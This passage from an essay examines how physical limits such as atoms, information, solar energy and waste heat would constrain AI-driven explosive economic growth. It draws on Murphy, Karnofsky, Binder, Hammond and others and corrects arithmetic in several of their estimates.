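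Other critics ask why atoms should limit value at all. The economist Bryan Caplan answered Hanson in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009) by imagining a universe that contains one person and a virtual reality machine in which that person is a god. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the real limit is information, and cited the Bekenstein bound, the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. For the galaxy this is about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits. Bits are not the same as value, but even an economy that began with a single bit and grew 2% a year would reach that limit in about 12,400 years. The limit is 36 powers of ten higher than the one based on atoms, yet the economy would reach it only about 4,200 years later.

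Karnofsky replied to such critics in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He grants that people might one day value some experience at 10⁷¹ times today's annual world output, but says this would mean that a person indifferent to risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because wellbeing does not rise in proportion to income. For example, someone whose income has doubled would not accept a 50% chance of death to keep the gain.

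In his other illustration, which involves no gamble, the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output, and every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would produce that much value in about 9,000 years. Karnofsky's figure is 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year. Another 1,200 years of growth would require 20 billion times as much value.

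Karnofsky says he never meant this as a proof that 2% growth is impossible. He asks why anyone should expect a trend that is a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years. He also argues that people who learned to create so much value would probably do so in a burst, as they discovered how best to arrange matter, rather than at a steady 2% a year. This argument is the closest he comes to deriving an explosion from the limit itself, but it applies only if people become that rich, and growth could fade away before they do.

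### Different lessons from the same numbers

Vinding starts from the same limits and emphasises the slowdown. In *The future of growth* (2017), he repeats Murphy's dates for the limits on energy use, along with Hanson's atoms calculation. He concludes that growth must fall to nearly zero very soon by cosmic standards, and that it may already have peaked. World growth has fallen from around 6% a year in 1965 to about half that now, although the economy has doubled three times since. In earlier history, three doublings usually brought faster growth.

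Vinding leaves open how growth will reach zero, and allows that it might first rise far above its 1960s level. He and Karnofsky therefore agree that growth will eventually fall to zero and that the present is exceptional. They disagree about whether the slowdown of recent decades or the acceleration of the past 10,000 years is the better guide to what comes next. Some of Vinding's evidence against an explosion is out of date. He wrote that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs did not seem to have kept growing after 2018, but it has since grown enormously.

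Murphy wants people to plan for the end of growth. In a post on Do the Math, he argues that avoiding the subject of collapse makes it more likely, since "mitigation requires direct acknowledgment". Karnofsky wants people to stop treating steady growth as the safe default. He compares the world to a plane speeding down a runway while the passengers discuss how to arrange their seatbelts. He is happy for some people to keep planning for steady growth, but thinks far too few are preparing for anything else.

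The two lessons conflict mainly over timing. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, citing Murphy's textbook, warned that growth might run into energy and resource limits before digital minds could spread through the galaxy. If energy use peaks within decades, which Murphy considers realistic, the economy may have to build the machines needed for explosive growth while its energy supply is shrinking.

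## How soon the limits would bind if AI made growth explosive

Most writers call growth explosive when it reaches 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. The economy would then double every 2.6 years. If energy use kept pace, it would grow as much in under forty years as it does in Murphy's four centuries. Explosive growth could therefore start well before reaching the limits, but it could not last long.

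### Room to begin

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that physical limits are too distant to prevent explosive growth. People use only about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches Earth, so energy use could grow several thousandfold before it matched that supply. They judged it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth this century. Elsewhere they allowed only a thousandfold increase, but that calculation underestimates sunlight by a factor of about four and overestimates energy use by a factor of about two.

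Land is scarcer. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand less than a hundredfold. Even a hundredfold expansion would take less than 18 years at 30% annual growth.

This is a good argument that explosive growth could start, but it overstates the room for growth because it compares demand with the supply of sunlight and leaves out waste heat. At 10,000 times today's energy use, supplied by fusion, Murphy's formula gives a surface temperature of about 80 °C.

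### How fast machines could build machines

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast physical production could grow in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The title refers to a feedback loop in which robots build factories that build more robots. They expect AI first to direct human workers, which might raise output about tenfold, and then to run factories without human workers. They tentatively estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year with today's physical technology. As robots became cheaper to make, the doubling time would shrink, perhaps to days or weeks. As evidence, they cite fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks.

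In an appendix, they check whether Earth would fill up with robots before growth became that fast. They assume that 5% of sunlight, about 10,000 TW, powers robots that each use 100 watts, as a human body does. That is enough power for 100 trillion robots, a billion times as many as the humanoid robots built so far. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings, and they think the manufacturing experience gained would be enough to cut the doubling time to less than a day.

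The energy figures are generous. Murphy's panels on all the world's land would supply only 7,000 TW, and 100 watts per robot doesn't cover building the robots or their factories. With 7,000 TW and a kilowatt per robot, the total falls to 7 trillion robots. But that removes only about four of the 30 doublings, so the conclusion depends much more on how quickly experience makes robots cheaper.

Damon Binder, a physicist at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has made the most detailed estimate, in a series that grew out of a project Karnofsky started. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that AI can do all the work people do, at a competitive cost, and that no other technology improves. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the machines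 and buildings each industry owns.

Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy also has to produce. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that would grow fastest if all output went into building more capacity. In an economy with only one industry, for example, $100 of machines might produce $80 of new machines a year, on top of replacing those that wear out. If the new machines went to work immediately, the stock would grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year and double in a little over ten months.

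In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder estimates the growth rate of the whole economy at 0.79 a year, before allowing for construction delays. With the delays, output would double roughly every year. If people consumed half of the output and reinvested the rest, it would double every 20 months.

The US economy grows far more slowly today because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to run them, but robots could do that work at little cost. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour.

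Yearly doubling would not start immediately, because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearer two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* gives shorter doubling times of four to eight months if factories adopt existing or older methods that suit cheap robot labour.

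One commenter on Part 1 suspected that chip production would be the main bottleneck, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. Binder was sceptical, since chips make up a small part of the capital required, but he said he had not studied the question in detail. His tables are good evidence about how much equipment is needed for production, but they cannot show whether AI will be able to do all the work.

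### A limit on speed

Murphy's limits cap how much energy people can use, however slowly they reach that level. An economy's growth rate is also limited from the start, because building an energy supply takes energy.

For solar power, this speed limit depends on the energy payback time, which is how long a panel takes to produce the energy spent on making it. Suppose a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. Its payback time is ten days. Even if all its output goes into making more panels, the supply cannot grow by more than a tenth per day, which means doubling about once a week. In general:

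maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time

Binder calculates that solar power built with present methods has a payback time of 1.6 years, counting all the inputs to its supply chain, so energy supply cannot double in less than about 13 months. This is the tightest limit of any industry he lists. An all-electric economy running on these panels would take about 17 months to double.

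The limit is loose in the long run, because today's panels contain a lot of material to make them last 25 years. In a fast-growing economy, a panel only has to survive until newer ones vastly outnumber it, so Binder designs a system to last one year. The panels are thin plastic sheets that roll out across the ground, with light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a cheap crystalline material, half a micrometre thick. Including batteries and a 1,000 km power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. After accounting for the factories and the delays in building them, he finds that energy supply could double every 16 days.

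That figure is speculative. Nobody yet makes such panels at scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would also run out at around 100 TW, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. But the energy needed for construction is spread over many components, so a mistake about one of them would probably not raise the estimate from weeks to years.

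Covering all land with Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 TW, which is 8.4 doublings above today's 18 TW. Energy use would reach that level in a little over eight years if it doubled every year, or in four and a half months if it doubled every 16 days.

### Years to the heat limit

The table applies Murphy's heat balance to faster growth. At 28 times today's energy use, waste heat would be about 1 watt per square metre of Earth's surface. That is more than a third of the 2.7 watts that human activity now adds, after subtracting the cooling from air pollution. At 14,700 times today's use, the surface would reach 373 K, the boiling point of water.

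| Growth in energy use | Years to 28 times today's use | Years to 14,700 times (373 K) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3% a year | 145 | 417 |
| 15% a year | 24 | 69 |
| 30% a year | 13 | 37 |
| Doubling every 20 months | 8 | 23 |
| Doubling every year | 5 | 14 |

*Own calculation, starting from 18 TW.*

These times assume that energy use grows as fast as output, that the energy comes from sources other than sunlight, and that people use it on Earth. In the past, energy use grew only about two-thirds as fast as the economy. If that ratio held, each time would be 50% longer, so yearly doubling of output would lead to boiling in 21 years instead of 14. But the ratio might well rise in an industrial explosion, because the economy would shift towards metals, machinery and construction.

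Murphy's formula also gives the temperature at which the planet would eventually settle. When energy use grows by a few percent a year, the surface temperature stays close to that value. If energy use doubled every year, the oceans would still be absorbing much of the heat, so boiling would come somewhat later than the table suggests.

Two papers from 2026 apply the same reasoning to AI. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that Earth's surface would reach 373 K in 67 years if energy use grew 15% a year. At that rate the deuterium in the oceans would last about 147 years, so a civilisation powered by fusion would overheat long before it ran out of fuel.

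The weak point is that Nachtrieb and Smith apply 15% growth, the recent rate for data centres' electricity use, to the world's entire energy use of 633 exajoules a year. Data centres used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly a four-hundredth of all energy. If only that part grew 15% a year, it would take 40 years to reach today's total, and the heat limit would be about 107 years away. A blog post, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), calls the 67 years an upper bound, partly because its author believes the calculation covers only the power for running data centres, but it starts from all the energy people use.

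A century is still a short time, but data centres may not keep growing at 15% for that long. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list reasons growth could slow, including higher electricity prices and more efficient computing.

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) assumes that an artificial superintelligence would raise economic growth to 35% a year, and calculates that the oceans would boil about 26 years after the superintelligence was invented. His calculation has energy use doubling every two years. He meant energy use to grow only nine-tenths as fast as the economy, but his paper gives 0.35 × 0.9 as 0.35 instead of 0.315. Correcting this changes the answer to about 30 years. The error matters much less than the assumption that growth would stay at 35% for three decades, for which he offers little support.

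### Ways round the heat limit

Solar power avoids much of the extra heat, but explosive growth would hit the limit on sunlight before the one set by boiling. That limit, which Murphy puts at 7,000 TW of solar power, is about 390 times today's energy use. Growth at 30% a year would reach it in 23 years, and yearly doubling in less than nine.

Greater efficiency would delay the limits, for some activities more than others. For computing, the theoretical minimum is the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Naudé argues that if the number of operations keeps doubling every two years, energy use must eventually grow at the same rate. He is right, but that could be decades away. The AI server in Binder's model uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, more than 100 million times the minimum for one bit. Even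 if each operation erased a thousand bits, efficiency could double 17 more times, which would take 34 years at one doubling every two years.

Heavy industry has much less room to become more efficient. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum of energy, and an industrial explosion would need enormous amounts of metal. People could spend more on things that need little energy, but that would not reduce the energy it takes to build more factories.

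Moving activity into space would remove its heat from Earth, and some companies already plan to do this with computing. Nachtrieb and Smith report that by April 2026 SpaceX had applied to the US communications regulator for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. A main motive stated in the application was the transition to a civilisation that uses the Sun's whole output. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that could profit from such a move.

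Orbital data centres would have almost constant sunlight, and their waste heat would not warm the planet because they would send only information back to Earth. Cooling them would still be a large engineering task, because in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiation. A surface at 300 K radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so one gigawatt of computing would need more than a square kilometre of thin panels radiating from both sides.

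Moving today's data centres into orbit would hardly change Earth's heat balance, because they use so little of the world's energy. It would matter if computing came to use most of the world's energy, as Nachtrieb and Smith expect, but factories, homes and transport on the ground would still give off heat. Putting factories in orbit would help more, though they would need materials from the Moon or asteroids, or a great many launches.

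Even in space, energy use could not double every year for long. It would equal the Sun's entire output after 44 years. At that growth rate, Nachtrieb and Smith's formula for the speed-of-light limit gives a radius of 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star, so growth would have to slow almost as soon as people left the solar system.

### Whether something else would stop growth first

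Many economists would expect growth to slow long before it reached these limits. Samuel Hammond, replying to Erdil and Besiroglu in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), struggles to imagine growth ever reaching 30% a year "on a sustained basis". He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before the economy settles at a much higher standard of living.

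Hammond argues that extra AI workers would bring diminishing returns and that new ideas are getting harder to find. Production also needs buyers, and people have limited time to enjoy what they own. As machines made goods cheaper, spending would shift to services that people want humans to provide. Finally, he doubts that present institutions could survive such rapid change. He compares the change to a car's acceleration, since a passenger can survive going from 0 to 60 mph in four seconds but could die going from 60 to 600 in the same time.

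Binder answers most of these objections in a later article. His calculation assumes no research, so it does not depend on whether ideas become harder to find. The economists Trammell and Korinek support him, finding that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Binder accepts that human services will become relatively expensive, but says this would not stop factories from multiplying.

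Hammond and Binder are partly measuring different things. Hammond writes about GDP, which depends on what people value, while Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. Measured GDP could grow by less than 30% a year while the production of steel and machines doubled. The heat limit depends on physical activity, so Binder's measure is the relevant one.

Hammond's point about demand is harder to dismiss. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling a year, output would grow tenfold in a little over three years. Binder expects people to want more than that, such as custom-built mansions, and countries to keep investing to avoid falling behind their rivals. Demand could plausibly reach 30 or 50 times today's output, enough to make waste heat a serious problem. Boiling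 the oceans would take thousands of times today's energy use, and consumers are unlikely to want that much. Only an arms race or some other contest for power seems likely to push production that far.

Tasks that AI cannot do might also hold growth back. Jones and Tonetti call them "weak links", because total output depends on the slowest parts of production. In their baseline projection, growth eventually explodes, but AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This figure is cautious because it leaves out any substitution between tasks, but it depends on AI taking over the other 19 tasks quickly. Jones and Tonetti instead base their projection on the slow pace of past automation.

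Binder thinks regulation would delay an explosion but not prevent it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, though if AI can do nearly all human work, they put the chance of such growth this century at only about even. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, since input-output tables measure what machines can produce and contain no information about what governments will permit.
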